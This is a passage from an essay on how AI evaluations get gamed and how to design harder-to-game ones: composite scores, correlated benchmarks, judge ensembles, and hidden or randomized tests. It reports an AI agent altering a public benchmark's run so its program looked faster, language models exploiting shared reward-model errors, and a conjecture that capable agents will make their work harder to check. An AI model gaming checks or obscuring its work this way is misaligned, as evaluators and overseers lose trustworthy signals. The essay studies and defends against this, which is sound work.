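The need for independence favours a small set of measures with different weaknesses over a long list of similar ones. *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure* (Browning and Veit, 2023), a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, proposes this for animal welfare science. Scientists in that field wanted measures that other scientists would accept as objective, so they concentrated on signs of stress, such as heart rate and the levels of certain hormones. Consumers and regulators who cared about animals gave the industry reasons to reduce those signs. Researchers and farmers then paid less attention to whether animals had pleasant experiences, which low stress doesn't show.

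Part of the problem was that stress markers were poor measures even before anyone made them a target. John and colleagues point out in their reply that stress can reflect pleasant excitement as well as fear. Adding other measures can correct that kind of error even if nobody is gaming the measures.

Browning and Veit recommend a few carefully chosen proxies, each with a direct causal link to a different aspect of welfare. They accept that adding proxies looks like a step on the "proxy treadmill", but expect the process to stabilize once the proxies cover the main aspects. They are confident that other fields can partly overcome proxy failure in the same way, although their commentary includes no data on whether the additional welfare measures have remained reliable under pressure.

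For an AI model that answers legal questions, testing calibration and reliability as well as accuracy would follow this advice. Measuring accuracy on ten more legal benchmarks would probably add less, because training on similar questions could raise all ten scores.

It is less clear that the set of attributes to measure would stabilize for AI models. An animal's needs change slowly, but developers keep giving models new abilities and people keep finding new uses for them. Wang and Huang argue that each new tool creates further qualities to check. Measuring more attributes therefore seems most promising for a narrow and settled use, where an evaluator can list the ways a system might fail and find a separate measure for each.

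## How evaluations of several attributes can still be gamed

Computer makers tried combining several tests long before AI developers did. In 1988, four of them founded SPEC, a non-profit consortium, because the usual benchmarks were small programs that a company could easily exploit. Dixit explains in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that SPEC wanted to time computers on a range of real applications instead. Its first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs. By 1991, compilers tuned to one of those programs were raising the combined score.

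### One component can carry the total

For each program, SPEC divided the time an older reference machine took by the time the new computer took. The combined score, SPECmark89, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios. SPEC chose this mean partly because a change in one program's ratio affects it relatively little.

One of the programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* reports that it spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. Several companies therefore bought or developed special compiler technology to speed it up. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a better one can make the program run faster on the same hardware. On one IBM computer, an enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster. It also helped a second program, nasa7, but had almost no effect on the other eight. With the enhanced compiler,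 matrix300 ran about 730 times faster than on the reference machine, while the other programs ran between 30 and 140 times faster.

A ninefold gain on one of ten programs multiplies their geometric mean by

9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25

One line of code could therefore raise the combined score by about 25%. It would have raised an arithmetic mean much more, from about 71 to 136 if the other nine ratios had all been 70.

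In 1992, SPEC dropped matrix300 and split the suite into one group of six programs that mainly use whole numbers and another of 14 that use floating-point arithmetic, which is common in science. Its members voted not to combine the two results into a SPECmark92, and SPEC urged companies to publish every ratio.

Dixit lists results from both suites for some of the same computers, which allows a rough retest:

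| Computer | Floating-point score, 1989 suite | Floating-point score, 1992 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 6000/560 | 143.6 | 85.5 | −40% |
| HP 750 | 116.1 | 75.0 | −35% |
| DECsystem 5900 | 36.2 | 29.9 | −17% |
| SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% |

The order stayed the same, but IBM's lead over the SPARCstation shrank from 5.2 times to 3.8 times. IBM's whole-number score, which did not include matrix300, fell by only 4%. Tuned compilers probably explain part of the difference, but the 1992 suite also contained many new programs, which may have suited some computers better than others.

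Dixit argues that many gains on SPEC's programs came from better compilers that also helped other applications. SPEC's current rules are meant to separate such gains from "benchmark specials", its term for methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they don't reasonably apply to independent software. One way to clear a method is to show that it speeds up part of an independently written, real program by more than 1.75%. The rules also require a "base" result, for which the tester must compile every program in a suite with the same settings. IBM's enhanced compiler had needed special settings for matrix300 and nasa7.

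The problem returned on a smaller scale with SPEC's 2017 suites. SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler sped up one of the programs, xalancbmk, using an optimization based on prior knowledge of that program. Over 2,500 published results now carry a warning, according to ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, or over 2,600 according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimization raised overall scores by less than 10%.

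AI composites also limit how much one component can contribute to the total score, but a small contribution may be enough to change which model ranks first when the leading models are close. Only a point separated them when Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index.

### Pressure on the people who run the evaluation

The owner of a composite also has to make many decisions, which others may try to influence. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, using indicators such as the time needed to start a business, the legal rights of lenders and the burden of paying taxes. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank hired, describes how staff changed the results for several countries.

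In October 2017, China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th. Its score had improved, but those of similar countries had improved more. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time and expected China to play a key role. Aides to the Bank's president asked how China would rank if the report counted Hong Kong's data as part of China's, and were told it would rise to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai, but the same change would have raised other countries too.

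A small group then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. After they changed three, China's score rose by nearly one point, which lifted the country seven places, back to 78th.

Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Georgieva and from the president's aides led to the changes, though they found no evidence that the president directly ordered improper changes. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reports that Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The investigators also found improper changes in the 2020 edition, including one that moved Saudi Arabia above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. The day after the investigators submitted their report, the World Bank announced the end of *Doing Business* (World Bank, 2021).

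The index's many components made the changes easier to justify. One of the three changes concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so staff could defend either value, and no other country had the same law, so no other country's score would change. An index with one simple measure would have given staff fewer opportunities to make such changes.

Choosing the weights creates the same opportunity. Suppose system A scores 80 for accuracy and 60 for reliability, and system B scores 60 and 78. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 69. With weights of 45% for accuracy and 55% for reliability, B leads by 69.9 to 69. Both weightings sound reasonable, and an evaluator who already knows the scores knows which system each one favours.

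The Bank also had a financial conflict of interest, because it sold governments advice, including advice on improving their *Doing Business* results. AI evaluators that sell services to the developers they rank have a similar conflict, although the World Bank case is not evidence that any of them has changed a score.

An evaluator can remove much of this opportunity by fixing the weights and scoring rules before seeing any results. Bank staff said they had a policy against announcing and adopting a change of method in the same year, but nobody could produce it in writing. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular independent audits and a ban on sharing rankings outside the team before the report was final.

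They also suggested giving outside researchers the underlying data. That alone might not have exposed the change to China's legal score, since the new value was defensible. But a dated log of every change would have shown three changes in one country's favour, made after a manager had approved the report for printing.

### Components that measure nearly the same thing

An evaluation with many components may provide little more information than a single score. Researchers check for this by measuring how scores correlate across models. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single underlying factor can account for most of the differences in their scores.

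Ho and colleagues estimated a single capability number for each model and measured how well it predicted the model's actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. They fitted only one factor and did not test how much a second would add, so this is not a full factor analysis. The result still suggests that a new benchmark of the usual kind will mostly provide the same information as existing ones.

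In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same overlap between capability benchmarks and benchmarks of AI safety. They used spectral analysis to find the combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models, and treated a model's score on that combination as its general capability. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with this measure. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, reports a high correlation for around half of the safety benchmarks. Other safety properties did not improve as models grew.

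Safetywashing, the term in the study's title, means presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer could do this without inflating any score, by training a larger model, reporting its higher score on a safety benchmark, and letting readers assume that the developer had worked on safety. The same could happen with any attribute that rises with capability. HELM's accuracy and robustness scores were strongly correlated, so a developer that advertised gains in both might be reporting one improvement twice.

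A second attribute, such as robustness, can still be worth measuring when it correlates with capability across models, since a more capable model may really be more robust. To show separate progress in robustness, an evaluator can compare a model with others of similar capability. If those models typically score 80 for robustness and the new one scores 83, the evaluator can credit the developer with 3 points of progress beyond what capability would predict.

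#### Shared ability and shared errors

Scores can correlate because they reflect the same ability or because they contain the same errors. Correlation from shared ability is harmless and even useful, because averaging several scores cancels some of their separate errors. Ho and colleagues found that an estimate combining several benchmarks accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task length that models could complete, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

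Shared errors don't cancel. If n scores each have an error variance of Ve, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average = Ve × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The variance of the average error never falls below ρ × Ve, however large n becomes. In the earlier example, where the errors in the gamed scores had a correlation of 0.5, a one-point lead in the average of four benchmarks implied an expected capability lead of 0.35. With 100 benchmarks, the expected lead would be only 0.40, compared with 0.97 if the errors were independent.

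Benchmarks share errors when the same action inflates several of them. For example, a developer that trains heavily on multiple-choice questions may raise its model's scores in law, medicine and history together. Disagreement between benchmarks can also mislead, because some of it comes from unequal preparation, as the equal-practice experiments suggested.

Overlapping components can still help catch gaming, because a score that breaks the usual pattern stands out. If a model's other results predict 60% on a coding benchmark and it gets 80%, an evaluator has a reason to look for contamination. The developer may just have concentrated on code, which is how Ho and colleagues interpreted some of the gaps they found. The check also fails if the developer has inflated all the scores together.

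### The price of combining rankings

These results are a reason to use components that differ from one another. But Zhang and Hardt (2024) found in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that the more the components differ, the harder it is to combine them into a stable ranking. They compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

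Some benchmarks, including HELM, rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins. Suppose that A beats B on three tasks out of five. A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%, so A comes first. Now a third model, C, enters, and the tasks rank the models as follows:

| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks | A | B | C |
| 2 tasks | B | C | A |

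Each model now takes part in ten comparisons. A wins three against B and three against C, so its win rate is still 60%. B wins two against A and all five against C, which raises its win rate to 70% and puts it first. Neither A nor B has changed, and A still beats B on three tasks out of five.

B's developer could exploit this by submitting C as well. C only has to be a slightly worse copy of B, so that it loses to B everywhere but beats A wherever B does.

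The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such defect. In Zhang and Hardt's version of his theorem, no method for three or more tasks and three or more models can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- No single task decides the result.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

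Win rates break the last condition. Averages of scores avoid that problem, but they depend on how widely each task spreads the scores. Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two tasks and B scores 70 and 76, so A leads on average by 75 to 73. Someone then replaces the answers in the key for half of the first task's questions with random ones. If each question has four options, both models will get about a quarter of those questions right. Their scores on the first task fall to about 57.5 and 47.5, and B now leads by 61.75 to 58.75. A is still better at the first task, but its lead there has fallen from 20 points to 10, so the task has less effect on which model ranks first.

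Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity in 18 existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and 11 that combine rankings. Diversity was how much the ranking of models differed between tasks. Sensitivity was the largest shift they could cause in the final ranking by making changes that should not matter, such as adding weaker models or random answers. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. No benchmark balanced diversity and stability better than a simple mixture of two extremes: one task repeated many times, which is perfectly stable, and tasks that rank models at random.

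The researchers looked for the largest possible change, so their results describe what a determined manipulator might achieve rather than what usually happens. Stability alone is also worth little, because a single leaked test can produce a perfectly stable ranking. Evaluators can test their own benchmarks with Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the same research.

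The trade-off applies only when somebody combines the components into one ranking. A profile leaves them separate, and a gate compares each system with a fixed minimum, so adding a weaker system can't change either result. A buyer choosing between two systems that pass every gate still faces the trade-off, but can use weights that suit the buyer's purpose.

### Judges with the same blind spot

Evaluators can also use several judges to score the same work. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and developers use reward models in much the same way during training. A model that learns to score well with one flawed judge may not produce better answers, so averaging the scores of several judges seems sensible.

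In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues trained several reward models on the same data and combined them into an ensemble. Language models trained against the ensemble exploited reward errors less than those trained against a single reward model. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some exploits still worked on both kinds of ensemble because all the reward models made similar mistakes.

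Suppose five judges each wrongly approve 20% of bad answers, and the majority decides. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the majority approves about 6% of bad answers. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from a shared weakness, such as a preference for confident prose, then 10% of bad answers fool all five judges and the majority approves about 11%. Adding more judges would bring the error rate close to zero if their mistakes were independent, but could never bring it below 10% if they all shared the weakness.

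The 10% figure applies to the bad answers a model gives before it has adapted to the judges. Training makes the shared weakness matter more, because bad answers that fool all five judges become more common.

Wang and Huang raise a related objection to replacing many separate checks with one judge that looks at everything. A single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge is. They conclude that such a judge controls a vanishing share of what matters as tasks become more complex. This seems too strong, because one number is enough if it closely follows the quality of the finished work. But it is hard to know whether it does, and a good score alone doesn't show whether it came from sound reasoning or confident prose.

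Different kinds of judge should share fewer weaknesses than copies of one kind. In a coding test, a program can run the code, a language model can assess how readable it is, and a person can try to use it. The evaluator should also keep their verdicts separate and examine any disagreements, which an average would hide.

### Whether tests can keep up with agents

AI agents pose a further difficulty because they combine tools. An agent with a web browser and a spreadsheet may use each correctly and still copy the wrong figure from one to the other. Wang and Huang therefore count at least one quality to check for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact:

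qualities to check ≥ T + α × T(T − 1) ÷ 2

T is the number of tools and α is the share of tool pairs that interact. The second term grows roughly with the square of T. Each new tool may take a developer about as much effort to connect as the last one, but testing it with every existing tool takes more effort as the number of tools grows.

Their Proposition 2 is that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers will fall towards zero. For example, suppose that 40% of pairs interact and that an evaluator can afford five checks per tool:

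| Tools | Qualities to check | Checks the evaluator can afford | Greatest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 | 96 | 100 | 100% |
| 40 | 352 | 200 | 57% |
| 100 | 2,080 | 500 | 24% |

The arithmetic is sound, but its implications depend on the assumptions. The proposition describes what happens as the number of tools grows without limit, and in the example an evaluator can still check everything when there are 20 tools. The proposition also counts every quality equally. If a few interactions cause most of the serious failures, an evaluator could cover most of the risk by checking 24% of the qualities.

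They go further and claim that an agent's behaviour must eventually become more distorted than it would be under any given level of coverage. This assumes that less coverage always means more distortion, which their earlier result doesn't establish. They suggest giving one model more and more tools and measuring its work on qualities that the evaluation omits, but they don't report having run this experiment.

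#### When the agent weakens the evaluation

Up to this point, Wang and Huang treat the evaluation as fixed. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to weaken the evaluation by producing work that is harder to judge. They call this the Campbell regime, as opposed to the Goodhart regime, in which the agent games a fixed evaluation.

The idea rests on diminishing returns. Imagine an agent whose useful output is the square root of the effort it spends, and which can also make its work harder to check. Suppose that each unit of effort spent on obscurity is worth 0.1 to the agent. With a total effort of B, one more unit of useful work is worth about

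1 ÷ (2√B)

This stays above 0.1 until B reaches 25. Below that level, the agent does best by putting all its effort into useful work, but above it, the extra effort goes into obscurity. Wang and Huang add that a more capable agent could then be less useful than a weaker one, at least over some range.

They present both ideas as conjectures and give only part of an argument for them. The assumption that evaluations get worse as agents become more capable is plausible, since long and complex work is harder to check, but better AI tools can also help evaluators. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents shows that agents can act on the systems around a test, but it is not direct evidence for the conjecture, which concerns work that is hard to judge.

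If the conjecture is right, adding attributes to an evaluation could become less effective as agents improve. An evaluator could respond by making work easier to check, for example by crediting a result only if the agent supplies a short record that a person or program can verify.

### Conditions that weaken these objections

The first condition is that a trick that raises one score should not raise the others. Suppose an evaluator tests a legal question-answering model in four ways: checking its answers against an answer key, asking it new questions about recent cases, measuring its cost per answer, and having a lawyer judge answers without knowing which model wrote them. Leaked answers would raise the first score but not the second. Polished prose might sway the lawyer but would not lower the cost. A developer could still game all four tests, but would need several methods.

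Gates stop a gain on one component from hiding a weakness in another. If SPEC had judged computers by their slowest program in 1989, IBM would have gained nothing by tuning a compiler to matrix300, because the slowest program was one of the eight that the compiler hardly affected. But when passing depends on a fixed minimum, one point can decide whether a system passes, so people have more reason to pressure the evaluator over that point. An evaluator that uses gates therefore needs especially firm rules for changing data.

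Publishing every component score lets outsiders find a suspicious result. ServeTheHome compared two computers with similar Intel processors, one newer and faster than the other. The newer one scored higher on nine of ten programs but clearly lower on xalancbmk, the program the older compiler had been tuned for. The totals alone would not have shown where the difference came from. This works only if the evaluator chooses the components and publishes all their scores, because a developer that chooses its own can leave out the one that looks odd.

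Publication helps only if someone can check the results. SPEC employs no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest. But it requires them to describe their equipment and settings in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and it can demand a new result when it suspects a breach. An auditor of AI evaluations would need more, including access to the same version of the model, the record of what the model did and the log of changes to the scoring. An auditor paid by the developers in the ranking would have the same kind of conflict of interest as the World Bank had when it both ranked governments and sold them advice.

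## Hidden, random and changing tests

Students who don't know which questions will come up have to revise the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended this uncertainty for civil service exams in 1830, as Ederer, Holden and Meyer note in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). A developer that can't predict a test might likewise prepare for more attributes than the evaluator can measure. A longer public list of tested attributes can't have this effect, because developers still have no reason to work on anything left off it.

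### What the evaluator and the developer know

Truong, Wang and colleagues explore this idea in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) with a mathematical model of one evaluator and one developer. A task in the model can be a single question or a whole benchmark. People need AI systems to do a range of tasks, some more often than others. The evaluator wants to maximize the average score across all of these tasks, weighted by how much each matters to society.

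Neither the evaluator nor the developer knows every possible task. The evaluator can test only the tasks it knows about. The developer may know about others, because AI companies build private tests for problems that outsiders haven't noticed, but it doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has. Some tasks may not have occurred to anyone.

The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score.
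2. The developer trains the model that it expects to score highest.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, runs the model and publishes the score.

The theory assumes that the developer cares only about its score and can't fake it, because the score on a task reflects the model's true ability at that task and not its memory of particular questions. The theory therefore deals with developers neglecting some tasks, not with cheating. Hidden tests can also make it harder to fake results with leaked answers, which is a separate benefit.

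### Why a fixed public list falls short

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks in step 1, only those tasks can affect the score. Truong and colleagues prove that, under any scoring rule, there could be missing tasks that make the developer's choice of model worse for society than another model. They imagine a model that isn't the best at the published tasks but is far better than any other at a missing one. If the missing task matters enough, that model would be better for society, but the developer has no reason to build it.

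This is a worst case. A public list can still work well if the missing tasks need the same skills as the listed ones.

### Drawing a task at random

Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its list secret, draws one task from it at random, and uses the result as the score. The developer's best response is to maximize its average score over every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Some of those tasks may not be on the list, and the evaluator may never have heard of them.

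The earlier example of four equally valuable attributes, where output is the square root of effort, shows how much this could help. Suppose the evaluator can measure accuracy and calibration but not robustness or speed. If the evaluator publishes its plans, a developer that cares only about its score puts half its effort into each measured attribute, for a total value of 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41. If the evaluator keeps them secret and the developer thinks all four attributes are equally likely to be tested, the developer puts a quarter of its effort into each, for a total value of 2, the maximum possible.

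The result is much weaker if the developer can guess which attributes are likely to be tested. If it gives accuracy and calibration a 45% chance each of being tested, and robustness and speed 5% each, it will put only about 0.6% of its effort into robustness and the same into speed. The total value is then 1.56.

Truong and colleagues put a limit on how much society can lose from such beliefs:

loss ≤ 4 × B × D

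B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. D is the distance between the developer's beliefs and society's needs, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of weights. If the beliefs match society's needs, D is 0 and so is the loss. In the example where the developer guesses well, D is half of 4 × 0.2, or 0.4.

The loss cannot exceed B, so the formula is informative only when D is below 1/4. A random test therefore guarantees a good result only if the developer's beliefs are fairly close to what society needs. In the example, the formula guarantees nothing, but the random test still did slightly better than the published one.

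The main weakness of the argument is that the developer works on robustness and speed only because it overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer that discovers the evaluator's real limits will go back to accuracy and calibration. Large developers could probably learn a good deal about those limits from the evaluator's publications, past tests and former staff.

### Simulations and one real agent

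Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the general knowledge test MMLU. They used 48 models' results on 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depended on each of eight underlying skills. In the simulation, the evaluator knew only 90 of the 400 tasks in the pool, and those 90 together required at most four of the eight skills. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the eight skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another.

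When the tasks were published, the developer concentrated on the four skills the evaluator knew about. Publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't solve this, because none of them required the other four skills. When the tasks were drawn at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best possible result. Meeting only one of these conditions left most of the shortfall.

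The simulation uses real question data but represents the developer with an equation. Nobody trained a model or observed how a company reacted to a hidden test, so the simulation illustrates the theory but is not evidence that real developers behave this way.

An informal experiment by Luu, in *The benchmarkpocalypse*, comes a little closer. Luu had an AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol work for about a month on a program that searches text for patterns. The agent was told to make the program fast on a broad public benchmark suite without overfitting to it. On tests that Luu had held back, the program was ten times slower than a leading rival, not counting cases too slow to finish. After Luu told the agent that hidden tests would also count, the program improved until it was 2.4 times slower than the rival.

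This evidence comes from one project, which Luu wrote up quickly, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra working time. Luu also found that the agent had changed how the public benchmark ran, which made the program look faster than it was. Still, the agent responded better to a hidden test than to a plain request not to overfit.

### Less noise means more leakage

A score based on one random task depends heavily on luck. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, its score from a single draw has a standard error of 30 points. Averaging over k random tasks reduces the score's variance from σ² to about σ²/k, as long as the evaluator's list is much longer than k. The standard error falls to about 9.5 points with ten tasks and 4.2 with 50. Testing rival models on the same tasks also helps, because an easy or hard draw then tends to affect them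 all.

But every task that the developer sees teaches it something about the evaluator's list. Truong and colleagues analyse a test that the evaluator repeats, with the developer seeing the drawn tasks after each round. They assume that the developer's beliefs match society's needs at first and that it updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. If F tasks exist and the developer has seen m, then

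share of its belief that comes from observed tasks = m ÷ (m + F)

This fraction takes the place of D in the earlier formula, so the possible loss grows with it. With F = 1,000, it rises as follows:

| Tasks per round | Variance of the score | Fraction after 10 rounds | Fraction after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | σ²/10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 50 | σ²/50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Using 50 tasks a round instead of ten cuts the variance to a fifth, but the developer learns far more about the test over ten rounds. The guarantee no longer holds once the fraction reaches 1/4. On a weekly leaderboard, that would happen in week 34 with ten tasks a round and in week 7 with 50.

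The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit. Leaking the evaluator's list of tasks is harmful because the list leaves out some of what society needs. If the tasks represented those needs well, a developer could prepare for them without doing harm.

### Fresh questions and new kinds of task

Many evaluators try to limit gaming by replacing old questions. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month using recent information. This helps against memorization, but developers can still learn what kinds of task usually come up and train for those. Truong and colleagues argue that evaluators must also find and add kinds of task they have neglected. Evaluators could find these through users' reports of failures, regular audits of what the test covers, or checks on whether the ranking changes with a different subset of tasks.

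Adding new kinds of task also makes the developer's knowledge outdated. Suppose the evaluator moves 10% of the test's weight each round to gaps it has just found. With ten tasks a round, the developer's useful observations level off at 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. The fraction in the table never rises above 0.09, whereas without corrections it would reach 0.50 after 100 rounds. With 50 tasks a round, the fraction levels off at 0.33. An evaluator that corrects its test quickly can therefore reveal more of it.

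The theory is less precise about how many tasks to use. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number, but in two simulations it gave about 10 and 12 when the best numbers were 3 and 34. In the second simulation, a wide range of numbers did almost equally well.

In practice, corrections are often slow. Truong and colleagues say that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers published hundreds a year. In their simulation, results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely corrected its list. They say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

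### Hiding the weights

An evaluator can also publish every measure but hide how much each will count. The magazine U.S. News used to publish the exact weights of the four components in its ranking of American law schools. According to Ederer and colleagues, some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise the typical student's test scores and created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would stop disclosing its full method.

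Ederer and colleagues study an employer who needs a worker to do two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer announces two possible sets of weights, each favouring a different task, and picks one at random.

Choosing at random which attribute to count can lead to more balanced work, as a simplified example shows. A developer has a budget of 12, and a unit of progress costs 1 in coding and 1.2 in reliability. If both have a published weight of 1/2, the developer scores highest by spending everything on coding, which earns 12 × 1/2 = 6 points. Now suppose the evaluator tosses a coin after the developer has finished its model, and counts only coding or only reliability. A coding specialist gets either 12 points or none, which still averages 6. A developer that makes equal progress on both gets 12 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 5.5 points whichever way the coin lands,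 and many developers would accept the slightly lower average for that certainty.

If reliability cost 3 per unit, balanced work would earn only 3 points, and more developers would take the gamble. Ederer and colleagues similarly find that hiding the weights is more attractive when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and when the employer badly needs both tasks done. Publishing the weights is always at least as good as hiding them if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or if the worker cares too little about risk to do both tasks.

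The coin toss discourages specialization only if the developer is averse to risk. A developer that cares only about its average score will respond exactly as it would to equal published weights. It may even like the gamble if most of the commercial reward goes to whoever comes first, since a specialist could win by a wide margin half the time. Random weights may therefore do little to discourage specialization among developers competing for the top of a leaderboard.

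### Choosing the measures afterwards

Manheim recommends diverse measures and also considers keeping them secret, randomizing them and choosing them after people have acted. He argues that secrecy works best when people understand the goal but not how the evaluator will measure it, because students who don't know the subject of an exam can't prepare for it. Secrecy wears off as people see who gets rewarded, so he thinks secret measures are most useful if the evaluator uses them once and then replaces them.

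Choosing measures afterwards lets an evaluator discard one that developers have gamed, and that threat may discourage them from trying. But it also gives the evaluator the kind of discretion World Bank staff misused when they looked for data points to change in China's favour. Manheim suggests having an uninvolved third party make the choice, and limiting it to which components of a published set to include or how to weight them.

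Randomization can remove the discretion entirely if the evaluator fixes the procedure in advance. For example, it could announce that the numbers drawn in a public lottery will set the weights. However, Manheim warns that people may see all three methods as unfair. A developer that would have come first under last month's weights will probably complain, and buyers may be confused by a ranking that changes when the models haven't.

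### What outsiders can't check

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does). They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design, as the College Board does with the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

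This compromise protects against contamination but weakens the bluff in *Strategic Evaluation*. If the published design mentions only accuracy and calibration, developers know they can safely neglect robustness. An evaluator therefore has to choose between letting readers judge what a score means and keeping developers unsure of what the test covers.

Content is also harder to keep secret from AI developers than from students. A student remembers only a few questions, but testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer's computers, where the developer can record them. Later models from that developer could then train on the recorded questions. The developer wouldn't have the official answers, but experts or a stronger model could work many of them out. The description of a session on private benchmarks at ICLR, a machine learning conference, calls contamination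 "impossible by design" if a model has never seen the test, but that may be true only of the first model tested from each developer. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, tries to exclude models whose developers may already have seen the questions.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The errors in FrontierMath may have lasted longer because few people could read the problems. A hidden test may also measure something slightly different from what its evaluator intended. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated this on 13 benchmarks by giving the hidden tests slightly inaccurate weights for the skills involved. Hiding the tests reduced gaming on some benchmarks, but increased it in every run on the instruction-following benchmark.

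Readers must also trust the evaluator not to favour any developer. Scale AI ranks models and also sells training data to their developers. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI's clients could gain an advantage if that data resembled the tests, even if no test question leaked.

#### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer sometimes has access to a private benchmark. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50.

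Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and didn't receive it until after announcing the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post criticizing the arrangement, Epoch apologized for its poor communication and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems.

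Outsiders can't easily verify such an agreement. It also may not rule out every advantage, since a developer could use the problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them.

The problems and solutions withheld from OpenAI allow a partial check for overfitting. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. On a harder set called Tier 4, it solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it didn't. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described as no evidence of overfitting.

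These results give no sign that access helped OpenAI, but they can't rule it out. The standard error of the ten-point gap on the main set is about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage and with one of more than 20 points. On Tier 4, the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage. Running other developers' models on the same two groups would be a better check. If those models also did about 30 points better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, the gap would reflect the problems' difficulty, but if their gap were much larger, access might have helped OpenAI's models.

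Epoch AI now discloses on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that 12 of the 338 current problems are public and that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the rest.

### Hidden tests of several attributes

Hidden tests and tests of several attributes make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A public list of attributes gives developers a reason to work on each one, but doesn't stop them from training on the test questions. Hiding the questions makes such training harder, but gives developers no lasting reason to work on attributes they know the evaluator can't test. An evaluator can get both benefits by publishing a broad list of attributes and hiding the questions for each.

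Random selection lets an evaluator discourage gaming across a broad list of attributes without testing them all. Suppose an evaluator has tests for 20 attributes but can run only five at a time. If it announces a fixed five, developers can neglect the other 15. But if it draws five at random after developers submit their models, each attribute has a 25% chance of being tested. A developer that cares about its average score then has the same reason to divide its effort across all 20 as if the evaluator tested every one. Unlike the bluff, this works even when developers know exactly what the evaluator can do.

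The same method strengthens gates. A developer that neglects one of the 20 attributes has a 25% chance of failing in any round. Over four independent rounds, the chance of failing at least once is

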